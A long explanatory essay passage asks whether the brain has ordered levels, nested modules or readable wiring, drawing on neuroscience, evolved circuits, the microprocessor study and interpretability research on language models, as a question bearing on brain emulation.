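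A ranking based on anatomy is more convincing if it also predicts how neurons respond. D'Souza and colleagues recorded 308 neurons in anaesthetised mice and measured the patch of the visual scene that each one responds to. These patches averaged 8.9 degrees across in V1 and 38 degrees in POR, as expected if higher areas pool signals from lower ones. To study timing, they used Allen Institute recordings from six visual areas in awake mice. *Signatures of hierarchical temporal processing in the mouse visual system* describes these recordings, which cover 12 to 24 mice per area and time spikes to within less than a millisecond.

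Areas higher in the anatomical hierarchy responded later. The correlation between an area's height and the time to its first spike was 0.88, but this was calculated from only six areas. When D'Souza and colleagues compared the areas two at a time, the timing agreed with the anatomy in 11 of 15 pairs. A late response also doesn't clearly show that an area is at a higher level, because its cells may be slow or its input may come by a long route outside the cortex.

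Other methods give a similar order, but the rankings disagree on some areas. *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons are a major route* reports a very similar ranking of the mouse's higher visual areas, using a virus that travels backwards along axons and makes the cells they come from fluoresce. Ge, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Logic of Thalamic Inputs onto the Molecular Taxonomy of Cortical Neurons*, recovered a hierarchy from the types of cell that the thalamus contacts in each area. Area LI ranked near the top in D'Souza's study but not in an earlier study of the whole mouse cortex, partly because the earlier study counted connections to non-visual areas.

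Signals also travel up and down the hierarchy at the same time. Barzegaran and Plomp (*Four concurrent feedforward and feedback networks with different roles*, 2022) analysed recordings from six cortical areas in awake mice and found a dominant upward stream, a second upward stream carried by fast rhythms, and two downward streams carried by slow rhythms.

Researchers can't inject tracers into living people to map connections, so the evidence for humans is indirect and comes mostly from scans. The hierarchy is clearest in sensory areas. The association cortex combines information from several senses and supports planning. *Inversion of a large-scale circuit model reveals a cortical hierarchy* discusses an account in which association areas in the same network might all occupy one level. If so, areas could be hardest to rank in the part of the cortex most closely tied to human intelligence.

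### Short routes through the brain

Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023), in *How deep is the brain?*, object that diagrams of the cortex leave out the rest of the brain. Every cortical area, high or low, sends signals directly to structures beneath the cortex and receives signals from them. These structures, which include the thalamus, the striatum (which helps select actions) and the brainstem, therefore receive output from all levels of the cortex at once. Under Suzuki and colleagues' shallow brain hypothesis, the cortex works partly as the familiar sequence of levels and partly as one very wide layer, in which about 100,000 small columns of cells compute in parallel.

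In the expenses office used earlier to define ordered levels, this would mean that the clerk and the line manager can each instruct the cashier directly, without waiting for the finance director.

Eye movements are the main example. In the classical account, signals pass from V1 to the parietal cortex and then to the frontal eye field, near the top of the hierarchy. But all three areas also exchange signals with the thalamus and send output to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that directs the gaze.

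The connections are well established. It's harder to show that the short routes matter for behaviour, but two experiments suggest that areas at the bottom of the ranking sometimes affect it through their own output. Tang and Higley found that mice learning to blink in response to a visual signal needed the cells in V1 that project to the brainstem. Takahashi and colleagues found that cells projecting from the primary touch area to targets outside the cortex were crucial for detecting whisker movements.

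These experiments used simple tasks, so they don't show that parallel output dominates in harder ones. Suzuki and colleagues don't deny that the cortex has levels, and they expect the cortex to be needed for new and complicated tasks. Their most testable prediction is that structures beneath the cortex combine simple features, such as the tilt of a line, with complex ones, such as a face, when a task requires an animal to use both together.

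Some of the same researchers have since built a model with a deep cortical pathway and a short one beneath the cortex, described in *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks*. The cortical pathway could learn tasks in which the rule changes from one trial to the next. According to Mendes's summary, *Researchers simulate novel brain architecture for fast and flexible decision*, the short pathway handles simple responses and the deep one handles more complex tasks. The model shows that this arrangement can work, but the researchers designed it with both pathways, so it isn't evidence that brains are arranged this way.

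The proposal is a reason not to emulate the cortex alone. It supports the claim that the brain has no hierarchy less strongly than its name suggests, because it adds shortcuts to an ordered system.

### Are there modules within modules?

Nested modules require parts that interact weakly with one another, and in one respect the cortex clearly has such parts. In monkeys, about 80% of cortical connections stay within a single area, and only about 5% go beyond the neighbouring areas. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* cites studies in which groups of areas identified purely from their connections matched known functional divisions of the brain.

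Researchers disagree about whether this nesting continues at every scale. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* describes the brain as self-similar, with each module made of smaller modules down to single neurons. Hilgetag and Goulas accept that data confirm modules at some scales, such as connections between cortical regions, but say that nobody can yet measure the detailed organisation at every scale. Modules are also more distinct in some species than in others. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* reports that they are less distinct and more heavily interconnected in the mouse's visual system.

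A network counts as modular in these studies if connections are denser within groups than between them. Simon's near-decomposability is a much stricter standard, under which one can predict what a module will do while mostly ignoring the others. A few connections between groups can have large effects if they are strong or if they control whether a group is active at all. Maps of synapses also miss chemical links outside synapses. In the worm, the neurons of the feeding organ looked almost self-contained on such a map, but they have many possible peptide links with the rest of the animal.

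### What brain damage can and can't show

Brain damage provides the best-known evidence for separate parts. Language is a good test because many people suppose that all complex thought depends on it. Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe language loss after left-hemisphere damage. The men could no longer reliably understand sentences where word order determines who did what to whom, but they could still do arithmetic, including problems where the order of the numbers or the position of brackets matters.

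Brain scans of healthy people support this. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) located each person's language areas by comparing responses to sentences and to strings of nonsense words. In the same people, these areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, holding information in mind or music. This is strong evidence that people don't use the same brain tissue for everything.

Losing a language ability after brain damage doesn't show that the language areas are a self-contained module, because a deficit can have several causes. After a stroke, some people can still write but can no longer read, even what they have just written. The classic explanation is that the stroke destroyed the left visual cortex and the fibres that carry visual signals from the right hemisphere to the language areas. If so, the patient has lost a connection, and the brain need not have a "reading module".

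Even two patients with opposite deficits don't prove that there are two modules. David Plaut (1995) trained an artificial network to get from written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired the network more on abstract words, and damage to another impaired it more on concrete words, although both sets contributed to both kinds of word in different proportions.

The location of a function can also depend on a person's history. Newport and colleagues (2022) found that people who had lost the usual language areas to a stroke around birth had good language and used the matching areas of the right hemisphere instead. A genetic plan that fixed language on the left would not predict this, but the finding is compatible with a plan that makes both sides suitable and favours the left. An average brain is therefore a poor guide to where some people's abilities would be in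 an emulation.

### Decisions across the whole brain

Recordings from many brain areas at once give a less orderly picture of hierarchy. The International Brain Laboratory (2025) trained mice in twelve laboratories to move a striped patch to the centre of a screen by turning a small wheel. The patch appeared on the left or right, sometimes so faintly that the mouse had to guess. The laboratories recorded 621,733 neurons in 139 mice, using 699 probes that covered 279 brain areas.

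Responses to the patch appeared first in the visual areas, as expected in an ordered system, and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity built up and also reflected the mouse's choice. Activity related to the upcoming movement and to the reward appeared almost everywhere. Traces of the decision appeared in many places rather than in a single decision module.

But, as with models fitted to recordings, activity can predict something without helping to cause it. A region that only receives a copy of the decision, to prepare the eyes or adjust posture, would also predict the choice, but silencing it would leave the choice unchanged. Some of the widespread signals also reflect movement itself, since a mouse about to turn a wheel also shifts its limbs and face.

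Zatka-Haas and colleagues (2021) tested this with a similar wheel task. Movement-related activity covered the whole upper surface of the cortex, but when they silenced small patches one at a time with light, the mice's choices changed only when the patch was in visual cortex or in one frontal area. In monkeys judging the direction of moving dots, Katz and colleagues (2016) found that silencing a parietal area with strong decision-related activity had no measurable effect on their choices. Silencing MT, which supplies motion signals, severely impaired their choices.

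Silencing experiments have the opposite weakness. If two regions can each do the job, silencing either one changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Silencing can also disrupt regions that relied on steady input from the silenced one. A convincing test would silence regions singly and in combination, and check whether the others compensate. Nobody has done this across the whole brain, so we know from the decision recordings that information spreads widely, but not how many regions make the decision.

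### Neurons that respond to combinations

Even within one region, it can be hard to assign a single role to a neuron. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and holding rules in mind, respond to combinations of factors, a property called mixed selectivity. For example, a neuron might fire when a monkey remembers a particular picture, but only if the picture came second and the monkey will have to recall it rather than just recognise it.

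Such cells are useful, though they look disorderly. Suppose an animal should go only when exactly one of two facts, x and y, is true. This rule is XOR, and a point neuron can't compute it from just two inputs, one that fires when x is true and one that fires when y is true. If a third neuron, z, fires only when both facts are true, the sum x + y − 2z is 1 when the animal should go and 0 when it shouldn't. With those three inputs, a downstream cell could also learn any other rule about the two facts.

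Rigotti and colleagues (2013) looked for this mixing in recordings from monkeys that had to remember the order of two pictures. The population's activity distinguished the 24 combinations of pictures and test type far better than it could have if each neuron had only one job. The variety of activity patterns collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests that the mixing helps the animal do the task, although the evidence is only a correlation.

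Mixed selectivity is evidence against a division of labour in which each cell represents one thing. It has little bearing on whether whole regions are modules, because a region can be distinct from others even if its cells are not specialised in this way.

Activity in the cortex also varies in many independent ways. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the mouse's V1 while showing 2,800 natural images. They found the pattern across neurons that accounted for the most variation, then the next, and so on. The nth pattern's share of the variation was roughly proportional to 1/n. If this held exactly across 2,800 patterns, the first ten would account for about 34% of the variation and the first 100 for about 61%.

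The number of patterns needed to describe the activity doesn't measure how complicated the function is. For example, if 1,000 neurons sit in a row and only one is active at a time as a spot of light moves past, describing all the activity as a sum of fixed patterns takes 1,000 patterns, one per neuron. But the position of the spot, a single number, determines which neuron is active. High-dimensional activity therefore rules out a description as a sum of a few fixed patterns, but other simple descriptions are still possible.

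### Wiring that people can read

Hierarchy in the sense of composition is harder to test with anatomy and recordings, because any neuron-level simulation is a chain of steps that each take few inputs, however the neurons are wired. Anatomists can instead ask whether a circuit's wiring reveals a short description of its function, as it sometimes does in the fruit fly.

The best example is a ring of neurons that works as the fly's compass, which Mineault cites as a case where wiring and function match closely. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) watched these neurons while a fly walked on a ball. A single patch of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, and it kept tracking the fly's heading in the dark, though less accurately. Neighboring neurons on the ring support each other's activity, and inhibition suppresses the rest, so one patch survives. A second group of cells connects back to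 the ring one step to the side. When the fly turns, the cells on the matching side become more active and push the patch along. The new heading is the old heading plus the turn, a function that takes one line to write.

The fly's visual system has a different kind of order, which is repetition. The circuit behind each eye has about 800 columns with nearly the same wiring, one for each point in the scene. Describing one column and how the columns are arranged therefore describes most of the circuit. Because of this repetition, Lappalainen's model of motion detection had only 734 unknown constants.

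The mushroom body, where flies learn about smells, is much less regular. On each side of the brain, it has roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which receives signals from about seven of the 50 or so smell channels. Caron and colleagues (2013) traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found that knowing some of a cell's channels didn't help predict the others. But Zheng and colleagues (2022) later used electron-microscope data to show that channels that respond to food smells connect to the same cells more often than they would by chance.

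Random wiring can be described simply, even though an exact list of the connections can't be shortened much. There are about 100 million ways to choose seven channels from 50, so recording the choice takes about 27 bits per Kenyon cell, or roughly 7 kilobytes for 2,000 cells. But the instruction "connect each cell to about seven channels at random" is one sentence, and a fly wired by a different random draw would probably learn about smells just as well. Only someone copying a particular fly's memories would need the list, because those memories are stored on the outputs of particular Kenyon cells.

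Some parts of the mammalian cortex are orderly too. In mice, each large whisker has its own cluster of cells in the touch cortex. In the visual cortex of cats, neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to lines of similar tilt, but Ohki and colleagues (2005) found that in rats, neurons that respond to different tilts are mixed together. Gardner and colleagues (2022) recorded grid cells, which help track position, in the rat's entorhinal cortex. The combined activity of a group of these cells stayed on a doughnut-shaped surface, even during sleep, so two numbers describe the group's state.

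Anatomical maps and recordings show regularities in the cortex, but nobody has yet traced a circuit in the mammalian cortex whose function is as clear from its wiring as that of the fly's compass. Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses in mouse visual cortex connect more often, but this is only a tendency. Clearer examples are lacking partly because the largest mapped piece of mouse cortex is a cubic millimetre, and few of its cells have been fully checked. Learning may also be a reason, since it shapes much more of the cortex than of the fly's brain and could leave wiring that makes sense only in light of the animal's experience.

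### The version of "not hierarchical" that fits

Anatomy shows that the brain is hierarchically organised in the sense of having ordered levels, at least for vision. But there is strong evidence that it has no single chain through which every signal must pass. Visual areas have many sideways connections and shortcuts, and they send output to the rest of the brain from every level.

The evidence partly supports the idea that the brain is made of nested modules. The brain has specialised parts, as the language patients show, but nobody has demonstrated that one can predict what a part does while mostly ignoring the others. The recordings of decisions make it unlikely that the parts are completely isolated, but they don't show how strongly the parts interact. The evidence on composition is also mixed. In the fly, some circuits follow a short, visible rule and others are wired nearly at random.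 For most of the human cortex, nobody knows whether such rules exist.

Even a perfect ranking of brain areas would do little to shorten the description of a brain. A complete ordering of 32 visual areas takes about 118 bits. It helps predict the layers in which connections start and end, but it doesn't specify which of the billions of cells they join.

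## Tests on chips, evolved circuits and artificial networks

Nobody has found a short wiring rule for most of the human cortex. This is good evidence that no such rule exists only if neuroscientists' methods would usually find one. Suppose someone gives a circuit a 50% chance of having a simple structure. If a method detects 90% of simple structures and has no false positives, a failed search should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the method detects only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

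Researchers can test a method on a system whose design they already know, such as a computer chip. They can also study artificial systems whose structure nobody planned, such as evolved circuits and trained networks. Evolution and learning shaped the brain without a designer, so if these systems usually come out tangled, that is some evidence that the brain's computation is tangled too. The evidence is stronger the more closely the process that made them resembles the one that produced brains.

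### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors. The resulting wiring map was equivalent to a complete connectome, and a simulation built from it could run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as the chip's behaviours and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

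Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. One instruction might add two numbers held in registers, small stores inside the chip. The adding unit is made of one-bit adders, each adder of logic gates, and each gate of a few transistors. The chip therefore has nested modules, each with a short description.

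None of the methods recovered this organisation:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | several apparent "cell types" | there is only one physical type of transistor |
| Remove transistors one at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | no transistor is specialised for a game |
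| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few transistors had strong preferences | the five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | rhythms that differed between regions, much like those in brains | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | some correct influences, but none from the accumulator (the register that holds results) to the other registers in Pitfall | the accumulator does affect the other registers |
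| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

Some of these results are correct but limited. A researcher without the design wouldn't know which ones to believe, or how to infer an adder from them.

The removal experiment is the easiest to misread. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong might belong to a circuit for an instruction that the other two games don't use when they start. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. They also accept that removing a part as large as the separate graphics chip might roughly distinguish functions. The evidence from people who lost language but kept arithmetic also concerns large regions,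 so this experiment weakens it less than it weakens claims about single cells.

The chip should be easier to understand than a brain because it is deterministic, it has one kind of part, and experimenters can do anything they like to it. But Jonas and Kording applied the methods without a hypothesis about the chip, and they started only three games and played none of them. Neuroscientists with a good hypothesis and a well-chosen experiment have done better, as they did with the fly's compass. Some of these methods may also work better on the brain than on the chip, because neurons with related jobs are often close together.

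The study therefore gives good reason to think that failing to find hierarchy in brain recordings is only weak evidence that the brain has none. It isn't evidence that the brain is organised like a processor, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising between the two.

It is also an unusually clear example of copying without understanding. The simulation reproduced the chip's behaviour from a wiring diagram and a single rule applied to every transistor, and nobody needed to know what an adder was to run it. It worked because researchers already knew how a transistor responds to its inputs, whereas modellers of neurons lack that knowledge about neurons.

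### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Engineers design chips so that a model at the level of logic gates is enough to predict their behavior. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit without that restriction. He used a reconfigurable chip, whose cells can be connected and set to perform different logical operations by software. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, within a block of 100 cells.

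This is easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, so the circuit somehow had to measure much longer intervals.

A computer program began with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. It made each new generation by mixing and randomly altering the bits of the previous one, drawing most on the configurations with the best scores. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the two frequencies without visible errors.

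Thompson then held cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered, and found that only 32 did. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit worse, in one case severely. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

A wiring diagram would leave out those influences. Engineers later used the circuit's logic and estimated delays to rebuild it in simulation and from separate chips, but neither copy could tell the tones apart. They traced the effect of the unconnected cells to small changes in the timing of signals passing nearby, but never fully explained how the circuit measured the length of a pulse.

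The neuroscientist Mark Changizi used cases like this in 2011 to argue against copying brains. According to the extract in *Mark Changizi on why we're not going to build an artificial human* (2017), he held that evolved circuits have "blurry joints", meaning their levels of organisation are not cleanly separated. If brains also have blurry joints, a copy may have to include detail below the level of the neuron, "perhaps all the way down".

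Thompson's circuit shows that selection can break scale separation when nothing discourages it. But Thompson tested every candidate on the same small patch of one chip, within a temperature range of about 10 °C. Outside that range, the output became unreliable. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different patch of the chip, the previous best circuit scored about 7% lower.

Genes have to build working brains in many animals, whose cells vary and whose temperature and chemistry change. An inherited circuit that relied on a quirk of one animal's tissue would fail in its offspring. Selection should therefore favour circuits that tolerate small differences, and these are also the easiest for a neuron-level model to copy. Thompson proposed making his evolved circuits similarly tolerant by testing each candidate on about ten chips held at different temperatures.

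Learning is a weaker safeguard because it happens in a single brain. A skill a person practises for years only has to work with that person's cells, so it could come to depend on their peculiarities. So Changizi's worry is more serious for an emulation of a particular person than for one with generic human abilities.

When the circuit was moved, another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score on the new patch, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. An emulation with accurate learning rules might similarly be able to correct some small mistakes in its other settings, though nobody has tested this on a brain.

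Experiments on neurons are better evidence than an analogy with silicon. Spieler and colleagues used about 15 changing values to match a detailed model of a rat neuron, which suggests that much of the biology below the level of the neuron can be summarised. But they were matching a simulation, not a real neuron, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of influence Thompson found.

### When simulated evolution produces modules

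Thompson's circuit had many loops and no obvious modules. He wasn't surprised, because nothing in his method favoured modules. Other researchers have looked for conditions that favour them.

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits that evolved were not modular. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* recounts that even circuits that started out modular quickly lost their modules, because selection kept new connections that improved performance but made the modules less separate.

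Kashtan and Alon then changed the goal every 20 generations, combining the same smaller tasks in different ways. For example, a circuit might have to report whether there is an object on both the left and the right, and later whether there is one on at least one side. If it has a separate detector for each side, only the final step has to change. With these changing goals the circuits became modular, and *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post based on Alon's textbook, adds that they reached a given level of performance much faster.

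Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks without changing the goal. Each network received an eight-pixel image and had to report whether both halves contained an object. In one set of 50 runs, selection rewarded only correct answers. In another, it also favoured short wiring, although wiring length counted in only a quarter of selection decisions. Each run lasted 25,000 generations.

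| Median result, unless stated | Correct answers only | Correct answers and short wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of runs in which the left and right inputs fell into separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to switch from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance.

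Clune and colleagues found that many kinds of network answer perfectly, but most of them use a lot of wiring and are not modular. Selecting only for correct answers does not push a population away from these networks. The perfect networks with the least wiring are modular, so also selecting for less wiring pushes the population towards them.

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) extends this to modules within modules. On nested tasks, networks evolved nested modules only when connections were penalized, and the penalty also made them adapt faster.

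This is the best argument from artificial systems that brains should have nested modules. Nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals, and Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that nervous systems keep their total wiring short. Thompson's circuit evolved for a fixed task with no penalty for connections, so its tangled structure is weak evidence of what evolution does when connections are penalized.

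Wiring costs and changing goals may not be the only causes of modularity, and they may not always produce it. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* finds that modules can also evolve when gene networks must produce different patterns of activity in different parts of the body. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* mentions gene duplication, which could create modules as a side effect. But in the simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, alternating between targets didn't increase modularity under any settings the researchers tried.

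There is less evidence from living things. According to an analysis that Clune and colleagues cite, bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* re-examines that link. The forum post on Alon's work gives many suggestive examples but no quantitative evidence that changing goals are a good model of real evolution.

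Clune's simulations also show a problem with inferring modules from a brain map. Randomly generated networks with short wiring tended to get higher modularity scores whatever they computed. Anatomists find that most cortical connections are short, so part of the clustering in the cortex could reflect pressure to keep fibres short, with no matching division of labour. In the evolved networks, the researchers could check that the modules did separate jobs, because they had set the task. But those networks were tiny, and the task divided easily into two parts. On a task that needed information from every pixel, penalizing wiring still increased modularity, but by less.

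### Readable parts in language models

Trained networks are a closer comparison for the parts of the brain that depend on learning. Researchers can read and change any weight, then rerun the network on the same input. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain networks by studying their internal workings.

Its early successes came from language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word. Researchers found small groups of components, called circuits, that do a recognisable job. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Kowalczyk", the model is likely to predict "Kowalczyk" the next time "Mrs" appears.

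Another circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". Some components detect that John appears twice, others suppress John, and others copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits like these use a small fraction of a model's connections and that some, including induction heads, recur across models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes matching and copying as basic operations that transformers, the usual type of language model, carry out with reusable circuits.

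Explaining what a larger model does in general is harder. Most of its artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, much like neurons with mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex. To deal with this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a replacement for its neurons made of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features stand for something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. The method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, then traces how features affect one another on a particular input.

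When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model produced "Austin". The trace showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce that answer. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is direct evidence that the model calculated the answer in two steps. The model also used a shortcut to the answer in parallel with these steps.

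They also found that the model planned rhymes ahead. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, it activated features for words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". Suppressing those features changed the ending. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

So a network that nobody designed in detail can contain readable steps, some of which build on others. This is evidence against the strongest form of the messy view, that trained networks have no readable organisation.

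However, Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The features reproduce the original neurons imperfectly, so each trace includes "error nodes", which represent the difference and have no interpretation. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, without explaining why.

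A description made of readable parts can still be long. Reading each of the 30 million features for one minute would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, not counting the time needed to study how they interact.

### Checking an explanation against a known answer

On narrow tasks, circuits account for much more of the behaviour. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the published circuit for sentences about Mary and John, which has 963 connections. They replaced the signals on all other connections with those recorded from different sentences. The circuit still gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time.

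A high score of this kind doesn't guarantee that researchers have found the right mechanism. Automatic methods usually choose the circuit whose output most closely matches the full model's when the rest of the network receives replacement signals. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits produced by four such methods, on four tasks in trained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit that scored better on this standard measure reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts.

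A modern counterpart of the microprocessor study repeated the test on small networks whose mechanisms were already known. Some altered circuits scored higher than the known mechanism, although they reproduced less of the network's behaviour.

The replacement signals are part of the cause, because they give components in the circuit inputs they would never get in normal operation, and a circuit can score well because it copes with those inputs. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases of wrong ranking, 96 of the rankings reversed. Silencing part of a brain has the same drawback. But the researchers' standard of comparison also used replacement signals, so it measures how well a circuit reproduces answers under those conditions and doesn't directly identify the true mechanism.

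In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) identify another way that circuit analysis can mislead. A language model may solve different examples of one task by different mechanisms, as a person might form "cats" by a rule but remember "mice". Current methods for finding circuits can merge these mechanisms into one circuit that scores about as well as separate circuits would. A neuroscientist who averages over many trials of one task could make the same mistake.

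Researchers are now automating the explanation of circuits as well as the search for them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 small transformer circuits with known components. The agents proposed what each component did and tested their proposals by intervening on the circuit. Their explanations were often useful, though none of the four underlying models was best throughout. Such agents could eventually reduce the time it takes to interpret a large model. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed analyses so far have covered small models, narrow tasks or artificial test cases.

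### How far language models resemble brains

Researchers have complete access to language models but have so far produced only a partial account of how one works. Neuroscientists have far less access to the human cortex, so their failure to produce a readable account of it is to be expected whether or not such an account exists.

Language models are weaker evidence about the brain's structure. A standard transformer has no penalty for long connections, and every layer can use the output of all the layers before it. It therefore lacks the pressure that produced modules in Clune's simulations, and a brain could be more modular than a language model for that reason alone. Engineers also chose the order of a transformer's layers, while any order in the cortex had to come from evolution and growth.

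Training usually starts a language model with random weights and adjusts all of them to predict text better, whereas a newborn brain already has a layout that evolution shaped. If the inherited rules behind that layout are short, as the size of the genome suggests, they could give the brain regularities that a trained network doesn't have.

The training data could bias the comparison the other way. A language model learns from sentences that people wrote, so it isn't surprising that some of its parts correspond to things people have words for, like Texas. People have no such words for much of what a brain does, such as keeping the body upright or recognising a voice, so its parts may be harder to name even if they are just as orderly.
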